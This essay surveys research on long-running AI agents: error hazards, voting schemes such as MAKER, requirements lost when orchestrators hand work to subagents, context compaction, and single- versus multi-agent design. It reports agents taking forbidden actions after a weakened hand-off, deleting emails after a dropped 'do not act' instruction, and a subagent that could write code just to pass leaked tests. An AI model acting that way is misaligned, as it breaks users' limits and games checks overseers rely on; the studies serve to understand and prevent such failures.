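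However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in a footnote in 2025. For example, a hypothetical agent with a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half would succeed at 59% of one-hour tasks. If all its tasks were equally hard, it would then succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks. Instead, it would succeed at 47%, and nearly all the tasks it completed would be easy ones. The hazard would seem to fall, although it is constant within every task.

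Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't separate these two explanations and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both succeed should equal the chance of success on a two-hour task. In the invented example, both chances are 47%. The two chances are equal for any mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If the hazard fell during a run, the chance of two successes on a one-hour task would be lower than the chance of one success on a two-hour task.

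In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard fell for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested that it rose. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings assume that repeated runs are independent, which the data can't confirm.

If an agent becomes less likely to fail as it comes to understand a task, handing the next subtask to a fresh agent brings back the risky early period. A fresh agent is the better choice if the risk of failure instead rises as old errors pile up in the context. Zhao's results are weak evidence for using fresh agents, since a rising risk of failure could also mean that longer tasks get harder faster for agents than for people.

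### Thinking in small pieces

In the late 2010s, long before AI agents could work for hours, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the nonprofit research group Ought developed an idea called "factored cognition". They asked whether many workers could think through a hard problem together if each saw only a little of it. Each worker gets a question and a small amount of time, and can either answer directly or ask other workers smaller questions. Those workers know nothing about the problem except what is in the question they receive.

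Its supporters were mainly interested in oversight. Nobody can easily check an AI system's answer to a question that would take a person years to work through. But if the answer rests on thousands of small steps, a person can check any one of them, and developers can train a model on steps that people can judge. The main doubt was whether all hard thinking divides this way. An accountant who has spent a year with a company's books may notice something odd that nobody would have thought to ask about. Supporters could answer that good enough notes might pass on even that kind of understanding, but the question was still open and needed experiments.

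OpenAI tried the idea on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at once, so the system cut each book into short passages. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The system also gave it summaries of the earlier text. People giving feedback on a passage had to read only that passage, which made it practical to train on whole books.

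OpenAI tested the best model on 40 popular books from 2020. Readers who had finished the books rated about 5% of its summaries as highly as an average summary written by a person, and most of the rest much lower. The summaries contained many of the important events but often read like a list of them.

Some of this loss probably comes from the method. The model decides what to keep from chapter 2 before anyone knows which details will matter in chapter 30. If chapter 2 briefly mentions the letter that later solves the mystery, a summary that omits the letter may still be an excellent summary of that chapter. Its end-state value is low, but a person who has read only chapter 2 can't tell. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs this method for books any more. It is still a clear example of how the summary of a whole book can suffer even when people can check every step.

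### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported the best-known result for very small subtasks, using a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, reported in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that the reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond about eight disks.

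MAKER gives each move to a separate model call:

1. The call receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the position that results.
2. The system discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It keeps collecting answers to the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. The winning position goes to the next step.

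Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree on one wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Since every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image,

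P(right answer wins) / P(wrong answer wins) = (p/(1−p))^k

One of the two answers must eventually win, so the probabilities add up to 1, and

P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps, multiplying these together gives

P(all s steps right) = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, the results are as follows.

| Lead needed (k) | Expected number of wrong steps | Chance of no wrong step |
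|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, by one vote divides the number of wrong steps by about 99 and adds only about one call per step. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

Voting on larger parts costs far more, because two answers count as the same only if every move in them matches. For parts of m moves and the same winning margin k, Meyerson and colleagues' formula multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. At p = 0.99, that is a factor of 2.7 for parts of 100 moves and about 23,000 for parts of 1,000. This is the main argument for making the parts as small as possible, but it applies only to systems that find errors by comparing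 complete answers, since a program that could check each move directly would not need the answers to match.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that got about one step in a thousand wrong. With k = 3, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success at that error rate. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The votes were independent enough for this to work. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong both times. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and rejecting long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still took 18 votes because the model kept reading the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it mistook the largest disk for the top one.

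Meyerson and colleagues also argue that very small steps are safer. Each call has little information and can do little, so it is easier to isolate and audit, and the agents have less opportunity to work together against their users.

### Steps on which most votes are wrong

Voting helps only if p is above one half. Below that, requiring a larger lead k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If a model is right 40% of the time on a step, voting picks the right answer 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% of the time with k = 10.

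In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where n red and n blue checkers have to swap places on a line with one empty cell. This takes (n+1)² − 1 moves. They put the winning strategy in every prompt, gave each move to a separate call, and used MAKER's voting rule with k = 3. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 checkers a side but only 16% with 12, although the number of moves rose only from 143 to 168.

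The model made almost no errors on most steps, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few. With GPT-5.2, voting solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15 and 96% with 16, so success depended more on whether the puzzle included a step that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong than on the puzzle's length. By contrast, in the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

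Most of the errors came from copying the board. When a move added a checker to a long run of identical ones, the model tended to write one too few or one too many. MAKER's format check rejects any position that doesn't list all 20 disks exactly once, and a similar check that counted checkers would probably catch many of these errors. Pushkin and Abbé left such filtering out of their test, so they may understate what the full MAKER system could do. But a designer has to know what to count, which is easier for a row of checkers than for a billing system.

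The paper's own remedy is a system called LEAD. When the votes on a move disagree, LEAD asks the model for the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made, then takes a vote on what the rest imply for the current move. With o4-mini, the success rate rose from 16% to 56% with 12 checkers a side and from zero to 76% with 13, but LEAD used more than four times as many tokens. It looks ahead only after a disagreement, so it doesn't catch wrong answers that are unanimous.

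The bad steps differed between models, so it may help to take votes from several models. Voting works less well when the models share a misconception. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to six of 198 hard science questions. Two of these turned out not to be real shared errors, and the other four came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models used.

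A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If γ is the correlation between any two voters, n voters are worth about

n / (1 + (n−1)γ)

independent ones. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Correlation therefore works in opposite ways for chains and for votes. It makes a chain of steps more likely to finish without any error, because the errors gather in fewer runs, but it makes a vote less able to remove the errors that do occur.

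### What the puzzle supplies

The Towers of Hanoi gives MAKER two advantages that ordinary work lacks. The rules already divide the task into moves. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real workflows have irregular boundaries that somebody has to discover first, though they test their own alternative on the same puzzle. Every prompt also includes the strategy, so the voters never have to work out a plan.

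The state is also compact. The next worker needs only the previous move and the positions of the twenty disks on the three pegs. Anything that happened 500,000 moves ago affects the next step only through where the disks are now. In the billing migration, the state would have to include where each attachment is stored, what the finance team does with old payments and which customers have already received an email. A short hand-off can't hold all of that, and the orchestrator would have to know which parts to include.

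Moving a disk also affects nothing but the disks. If every position is right, there is nothing else to check, so completing every subtask completes the whole task. Importing a customer record, by contrast, also sends an email that no test checks.

Voting doesn't fix instructions that leave something out. Suppose five copies of the importing subagent vote on where to load the customer data. Their instructions omit the rule about European data, so all five choose the default location in the United States, which is correct given those instructions. The p in the formula is the chance that a voter correctly answers the question it received. It doesn't measure whether that question was missing information.

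Voting could even make the omission more likely. A model with general knowledge of privacy law might sometimes wonder about the European customers. Suppose one copy in ten would stop and ask where the data will be stored, while the other nine would go ahead. A single subagent then has a 10% chance of catching the problem. With voting and k = 3, the chance that "stop and ask" wins is

1 / (1 + 9³) ≈ 0.14%

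The system has removed the one useful objection as if it were a random error. A designer could avoid this by letting any objection stop the work, as a single red flag does for a badly formatted answer, but the agents would then also stop for many objections that don't matter.

### Beyond known plans

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one), and they tested only execution. They name three open problems. The first is extending the method to insights, where the number of steps is unknown and two good answers may not match word for word. The second is correlated errors, since one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. The third is whether, for some important problems, a suitable division is "not possible or is computationally infeasible to discover".

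In a small first test, agents worked out for themselves how to split up multiplication problems. Some agents proposed ways to split a calculation into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were simple enough to solve. With enough votes, GPT-4.1-mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits. However, each product still has one correct answer, and calculating it changes nothing else.

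A later test used a task closer to office work. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had agents work out the value-added tax on invented sales within and between countries. Every case needs the same five decisions: what kind of product was sold, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether the sale is exempt, and whether the customer has to account for the tax instead of the supplier. Santos kept the model, tools and checks the same and changed only how many workers shared the five decisions. Each arrangement handled 40 cases five times.

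| Workers | Correct results | Wrong results in which the last decision was the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 33 of 56 |
| 2 | 83% | 19 of 34 |
| 3 | 83% | 17 of 34 |
| 5 | 77% | 39 of 46 |

Giving each decision its own worker nearly eliminated early mistakes about which country's rules applied. But it moved many of the errors to the last decision, where a worker had to combine all the earlier decisions without having made any of them. The two medium-sized divisions did best, as LEAD's wider view did in the checkers puzzle. With only 40 cases, the ranking is tentative, and none of the comparisons Santos planned in advance remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

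Santos also replaced one worker's record with a false one that had the right format and cited a plausible rule. The false record could pass the checks, which tested whether a record was complete and consistent with the rule it cited. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, most of all where the work was most finely divided.

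## Requirements lost when one agent hands work to another

Santos planted the false record on purpose, but agents can produce similar records by accident. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, explains that an orchestrator assigns a subtask by writing a prompt and gets back only the result.

A requirement can be lost or weakened in either direction without any step failing. A subtask and its test usually come from the same description, so a requirement missing from one tends to be missing from the other. In the billing migration, an orchestrator that didn't tell the importing subagent about the rule for European data would probably leave that rule out of the import test too.

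*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of how requirements are lost when one agent hands work to another, including one by Li and Wang on rules for financial governance. In that study, no facts about company policy weakened or disappeared when a single agent did all the work. With an orchestrator and subagents, the rate of weakened or missing facts rose to 85% for one mid-sized model.

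### An investment mandate without its limits

In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) traced one such error through a nine-stage chain. In their test, FinSkillBench-Desk, an agent chooses a portfolio for a client from 30 American stocks. The client's mandate limits how much of the portfolio can be in any one stock or sector. It also limits the portfolio's beta (how strongly it moves with the market) and its tracking error (how far its returns stray from those of a benchmark index).

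The researchers ran GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, through the chain 33 times with correct inputs supplied at every stage and 33 times with its own earlier outputs as inputs. All 33 portfolios met the mandate in the first set of runs and none did in the second, although the average scores for the separate stages were almost the same in both.

| Stage | Score with correct inputs | Score with the agent's own outputs |
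|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn the mandate into a list of limits | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2. Research the companies | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3. Form a view of expected returns | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4. Construct the portfolio | 0.751 | 0.000 |
| 5. Monitor it for breaches of the mandate | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 6. Test it against market shocks | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7. Identify its main risks | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8. Propose trades to fix any breaches | 1.000 | 1.000 |
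| 9. Rebalance the portfolio | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The error began in stage 1, where the agent wrote a plausible list of limits but not in the form the later stages required. For example, it might have written "single-stock cap" where the next program looked for "maximum position". The score for this stage measured only the structure of the answer, so it was 0.5 in both cases.

Stages 2 and 3 concern the companies, not the client's limits, so the error did no harm there. In stage 4, the program that collects the limits could not find the ones on positions, sectors, beta and tracking error. It continued without them and gave no warning. The agent then built a portfolio that was close to the best possible one (0.934 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) but broke the mandate.

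In stage 5, the agent compared this portfolio with the same faulty list and found no breach. The next three stages relied on that list too, so the agent had no reason to propose a correction. The failure appeared only after stage 9, when the researchers' scoring program compared the final portfolio with the original mandate.

The monitoring stage earned a perfect score because the scoring program checked whether the agent had handled its input correctly. If a list has no position limit, "no breach" is the right answer. Bek and colleagues call this "silent competence". Construction was the exception, and its score fell to zero. Anyone who saw that score would have been warned, but it came from the researchers, and the agent's own checks found no problem.

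The result shows that this kind of failure can happen but doesn't measure how often. All the runs used one model, one mandate and one set of tools, so the 33 failures may well be one mistake repeated. The tool that chose the portfolio also could not express limits on beta or tracking error, so a perfect list would not have fully solved the problem. The result with correct inputs also overstates performance, because the researchers' inputs kept any mistake in one stage from reaching the next.

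Bek and colleagues recommend supervising stages 1 and 4 and checking compliance against the original mandate instead of the agent's version of it, but they did not test either recommendation.

### Three ways to lose a requirement

An orchestrator may never learn of a requirement, may know it but not pass it on, or may pass it on to a subagent that ignores it. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) counted all three failures. In the benchmark, a model builds an AI agent for a business, such as an agent that checks documents against company policy. An orchestrator interviews a simulated business user, who gives details only when asked, and then delegates the coding to a subagent that sees only the orchestrator's written instructions.

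The researchers searched 292 finished builds by seven models for the exact field names the new agent uses to receive documents and return answers. They chose field names because a program can easily check whether a name appears in the code. They found 54 failures.

| Cause | Failures | The same cause in the billing migration |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator never obtained the detail | 19 | Nobody asks where European data may go |
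| The orchestrator had it but did not pass it on | 29 | The orchestrator knows the rule but only tells the subagent to load the file |
| The subagent received it and still made the mistake | 6 | The subagent reads the rule and uses the American default anyway |

The 29 losses in the hand-off affected about 10% of all builds. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers blamed the subagent whenever the orchestrator passed on a detail only after the subagent had written the code. Business rules and the user's answers can also be lost in a hand-off, but they are much harder to count than field names.

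### Requirements that nobody asked about

The best model in *AppSci-Bench*, Claude Opus 5, obtained 65% of the relevant information from the business user. Human participants, who could use an AI assistant, obtained 83%, though this figure is rough because there were only two human attempts per task.

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether giving the model the full specification at the start would help. Scores rose in all four comparisons, by 7 to 20 points out of 100, but they did not test whether the gains exceeded the normal variation between builds. Scores also tended to be higher when the model obtained more information, but mostly because stronger models were better at both asking for information and building.

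A full specification helps only if somebody can write one. In the billing migration, the managers might not know that clerks look up old payments, so the orchestrator would have to ask the clerks.

### Details that the orchestrator leaves out

In one *AppSci-Bench* build, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create an agent that reviews documents supplied in a field called "file_data". The orchestrator had this name but told the subagent that the text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed three other names, so the finished agent never read the documents. This build scored 0.37, while another build whose instructions mentioned the file data scored 0.50.

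Stronger models made this mistake less often. In 18 builds per model, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never left the name out, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 left it out four times each, and the weakest model left it out eight times. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the specification as a file, so that no agent has to retype it. They have not tested this in their own harness, but three of the models also ran in Claude Code or Codex, where the same agent reads the specification file and writes the code. In those runs, the models read every attachment.

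In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how well 33 commercial models work out what each subagent needs to know. They gave the models 110 descriptions of teams of two to six agents. Each description came with 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order, plus advice on prompt writing that was no use to any subagent. The models listed the pieces each agent needed in one version of the test and wrote the agents' prompts in the other. An answer passed only if every agent got everything it needed and nothing else.

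The models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, and Claude Fable 5 passed 31.4%. These rates overstate the problem of missing information, because including one unnecessary piece also counts as a failure. When Opus 4.8 listed the pieces, it included 95% of those the agents needed but passed only 18% of the time.

The omissions still followed a pattern. Models often left out background that several agents shared. Depending on the team and the role, it was missing for 12% to 45% of the agents that needed it. The rule about European data is similar because it applies to the whole migration and does not obviously belong to any one subtask.

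Giving every subagent all the information would prevent omissions, but it would fill up their contexts and can cause other problems. For example, a coding subagent might receive the private tests meant for its reviewer and write code just to pass them. But repeating a short rule, such as the one about European data, adds only a sentence to each subagent's context.

The researchers tried three remedies on the version in which models write the prompts:

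- Worked examples raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 percentage points for teams of two and 30 points for teams of three, but helped little with teams of five. Two other small models never passed, with or without examples.
- Having three small models first write down what each subagent needed, and why, raised none of their pass rates.
- More reasoning helped only up to a point. GPT-5.5 passed 63% of the time at medium effort and 53% at both low and high effort.

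*PerspectiveGap* scores the prompts without running the subagents, so it can't show how often a missing piece would have damaged the work. Its scoring program can also reject a good paraphrase.

### Requests that change in the rewriting

An orchestrator can also lose a requirement by adding something. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, look up facts such as the years in which five books came out. Either one agent did all the searching, or an orchestrator had to delegate each item to a subagent that used the same model. Accuracy averaged 77% in both setups for facts from before the models' training ended. For more recent facts, it averaged 75% with one agent and 66% with delegation.

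The questions about books gave only the titles, and orchestrators often added each work's type. When GPT-5 had to delegate and added this detail, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% for new ones. For example, it turned a question about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* into one about a song with the same title. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, so its answer would have passed any test based on the question it received.

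Part of the problem was that the original request was ambiguous. A single agent had the same request, but it could still see the original list when it read the search results, so it had a better chance of correcting a wrong guess. A subagent may not question the orchestrator's guess even when it finds evidence against it. GPT-5 asked one subagent about a film called *The Calamity Club*. The search results mentioned the 2026 novel of that name three times, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer.

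Stojanovska and colleagues did not test a ban on added details. They point out that a ban could do harm, because a correct addition, such as the author's name, can help a subagent find the right book.

### Conditions that become advice

A requirement can also reach the next agent but no longer be binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), using 1,296 runs of invented office tasks. In one task, an agent has to send a summary about a supplier to someone outside the company before a deadline. Sending it requires a security review, and the approval is missing.

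In each run, a reviewer with the full record identified the missing approval, another model call wrote a hand-off, and an executor chose an action without seeing the full record. The researchers kept only runs in which the reviewer was right, so any loss had to happen after the review. They then varied how the hand-off was produced.

| What happened to the condition | No longer binding in the hand-off | Executor chose a forbidden action |
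|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summarized several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Surrounded by repeated remarks that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Compared with an earlier case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |

In the supplier example, the hand-off described the approval as a formality that could wait until after the deadline. The executor noted that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. A search for the word "approval" would have found it in every message.

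These rates do not measure how often requirements weaken in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the hand-offs to make weakening more likely and told the executor not to stop for warnings alone. The rates also varied widely by model. Across all test conditions, GPT-5.4 mini weakened the requirement in 23% of runs and never chose a forbidden action. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning turned on, weakened it in 65% and chose a forbidden action in 58%.

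Executors never broke a condition that reached them directly, so the failures came from the hand-offs. Subagents in *AppSci-Bench* also rarely ignored the field names. However, agents don't always follow clear instructions. Oota and colleagues found that they often departed even from plans they had written themselves.

Sun and colleagues tested 64 hand-offs, nearly all of them damaged, each run twice, and found that restoring the full condition reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only a label that told the executor to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81% to zero, but adding only the unmet requirement left them at 73%. The executor needed to know that the missing approval blocked the action, not just that it was missing.

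The other remedy left the hand-offs unchanged and told the executor to check for authorization, which reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%. This is easier to apply than restoring the missing condition, which requires a correct copy like the one the researchers had. But the hand-offs still lacked the condition, so the next agent to read one would face the same risk unless it was also told to check for authorization.

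### When an agent summarizes its own work

A single agent also hands work to itself. When its context is nearly full, most harnesses have it write a summary, delete the old context and continue from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined this process on long tasks, including one in which agents rebuild a program from its behavior. Three rules prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and basing the new version on the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

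If every summary lost a third of the remaining rules, almost none would be left after ten. Rules that survive the first summary therefore seem less likely to be lost in later ones, though this could partly reflect which runs were long enough to need ten summaries. This pattern suggests checking the first summary most carefully.

Lost rules would be hard to notice from the results. Summarizing more often did not clearly lower scores on this task, because the agent could reread its files to see what it had built, but the rules existed only in the context. In real sessions between people and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

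In a more serious example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and tells it not to act until further notice. The summary leaves out that instruction, and when the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails. The proposed remedy is to store such instructions separately from the summary. Chen and colleagues report that a separate channel of this kind restored the dropped constraints in earlier work.

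### Problems that the subagent does not report

Information can also disappear on the way back to the orchestrator. When websites refused access to a page in *Lost in Delegation*, single agents still answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate. A single agent could see the refusal and try another source, but an orchestrator that didn't receive that information might send a new subagent to the same page.

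Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report pages they could not open. On questions about economic growth in 2025, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% when it was required to delegate, still far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. An instruction not to repeat searches made little difference.

Orchestrators occasionally ignored a correct report. One rejected the right publication year for a novel because it remembered a later one. This happened with fewer than 1% of correct answers, so bad questions and missing reports probably caused much more of the loss.

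### Writing the requirements down as a list

Several of these failures seem to call for passing along an explicit list of requirements with the work. Chen and colleagues tested a strict version, in which the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word from the request and adds a condition that a program can check. The program then checks the final decision against every item on the list.

With two small models and no tampering with the messages, this did slightly worse than an ordinary structured hand-off. With one model, the final decision broke a requirement in 11.1% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary hand-off. With the other, the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. The researchers did not test whether chance could explain these differences.

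The weak point was the first step, as in FinSkillBench-Desk. In tests with a third model, which also included deliberate tampering, replacing the orchestrator's list with a correct one removed every remaining violation. Chen and colleagues also tried stricter checks of the list on recorded runs, but the checks refused 11% to 46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model.

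## One agent or several

A single agent that does all the work has no subagents to misinform, but everything it reads stays in its context until the harness has to summarize it. In June 2025 two companies that build agents gave seemingly opposite advice about this trade-off, one day apart.

### The two positions in 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a Claude feature that answers questions by searching the web and a user's files. An orchestrator plans the search and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent begins with an empty context, researches its own part of the question, and sends back a short list of findings. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology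 companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

This doesn't show that dividing the work caused the gain. By Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so the team probably used far more tokens on each question than the single agent did. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to this greater token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Separate contexts still matter in this account, because they let a system use more tokens than one agent's context can hold. Anthropic advised against teams for work where agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and it thought most coding tasks had fewer parts that could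 run in parallel than research did.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argues against teams of agents, based on the experience of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. The first may misunderstand and produce something like Super Mario Bros., and the second may produce a bird that moves wrongly. Showing both subagents the original request and the full record of the work so far would help with these mistakes, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles because neither subagent can see what the other is doing.

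Yan's explanation is that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that writes code also chooses a style, a way of naming things and a way of handling unusual cases, usually without recording these choices. This differs from losing a requirement in the hand-off, because the request never mentioned style. Either style would have been fine if both subagents had used it. The conflict resembles Kotawala's two election forecasts, which were each acceptable on their own but not when combined.

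Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with another model to compress the history when it gets too long. Compression can lose information too. Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped the rules of a task.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic's research subagents only read, and two agents can read the same website without either changing it for the other. Yan noted with approval that Claude Code at the time used subagents mainly to answer questions and never ran them alongside the main agent. Agents that write at the same time were the harder case.

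### How both companies changed their advice

In January 2026 Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* recommended starting with one agent. Some teams had spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. Anthropic listed three situations in which several agents consistently did better: when irrelevant material fills the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when specialized agents can choose tools or focus on their work more reliably. Multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, and they often took longer despite working in parallel because they did much more work in total.

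Anthropic also advised dividing a task by the context each part needs rather than by type of work. If one agent writes a feature, a second tests it and a third reviews it, all three need to understand the same feature, and each hand-off loses some of that understanding. The billing migration has the same problem, because export, conversion and import are different types of work but all require knowing what belongs to a customer record. A single agent handling all three steps would have more chances to notice that the attachments were still in the old storage.

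By October, Anthropic was advising developers on when to move subagents' work back into the main agent. The main agent can load instructions and tools only when it needs them, which can improve quality and reduce cost and delay.

Cognition moved towards using more agents. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that teams of agents now work in practice if only one agent writes and the others advise. A second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Cognition sells Devin, and its figures don't show how many bugs Devin would have found by checking its own work for the same amount of time.

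The reviewer works best if it has seen none of Devin's earlier context, although Yan's first essay recommended sharing everything. Without the user's instructions, the reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and it may question an insecure design that the user asked for. It also has a much shorter context than an agent that has been working for hours. A fresh context therefore seems useful for finding bugs, but deciding which ones to fix still takes the full context, so Devin, which knows the user's instructions, makes that decision.

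Devin can also split a larger job among copies of itself. Getting this to work was harder than Cognition expected, because the managing agent gave overly detailed instructions about code it had little information on, and assumed that the other agents had whatever information it had. Agents also didn't pass on discoveries that affected the others unless Cognition designed the system to make them.

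### A comparison of 260 configurations

Both companies were mostly reporting on their own products. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a controlled comparison at Google and MIT. They kept the tools and prompts the same and changed how the agents worked together:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
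- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task with each other over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some discussion between the agents.

The researchers tested these five designs with nine models on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations instead of 270. Teams and single agents had the same limit on total steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

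The table shows average success for the single agents and the relative change for two kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
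| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The 80.8% gain on financial analysis was a rise in success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, success fell from 56.8% to 17.0% with independent agents, and every other kind of team did worse than a single agent. Decentralized teams did best on web searches and office tasks, with gains of 9.2% and 5.6%. Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%.

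The records of the runs help explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting was worth assigning. In finance, a single agent moved from one source to the next and covered too few of them. A team could have one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assess the effect on operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings.

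Kim and colleagues scored the two benchmarks almost equally for complexity, at 0.41 for finance and 0.42 for PlanCraft on a scale from 0 to 1, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. The main difference was that an analyst can study revenue and costs separately, whereas each crafting step changes what the next one can use.

### What the error figures measure

In the study's best-known result, independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralized teams by 4.4. Kim and colleagues argue that an orchestrator can stop a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

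However, these figures don't count failed tasks. They estimate, from the tokens in the records, how much extra work came from failures of coordination. The study has another measure for failed tasks:

error amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

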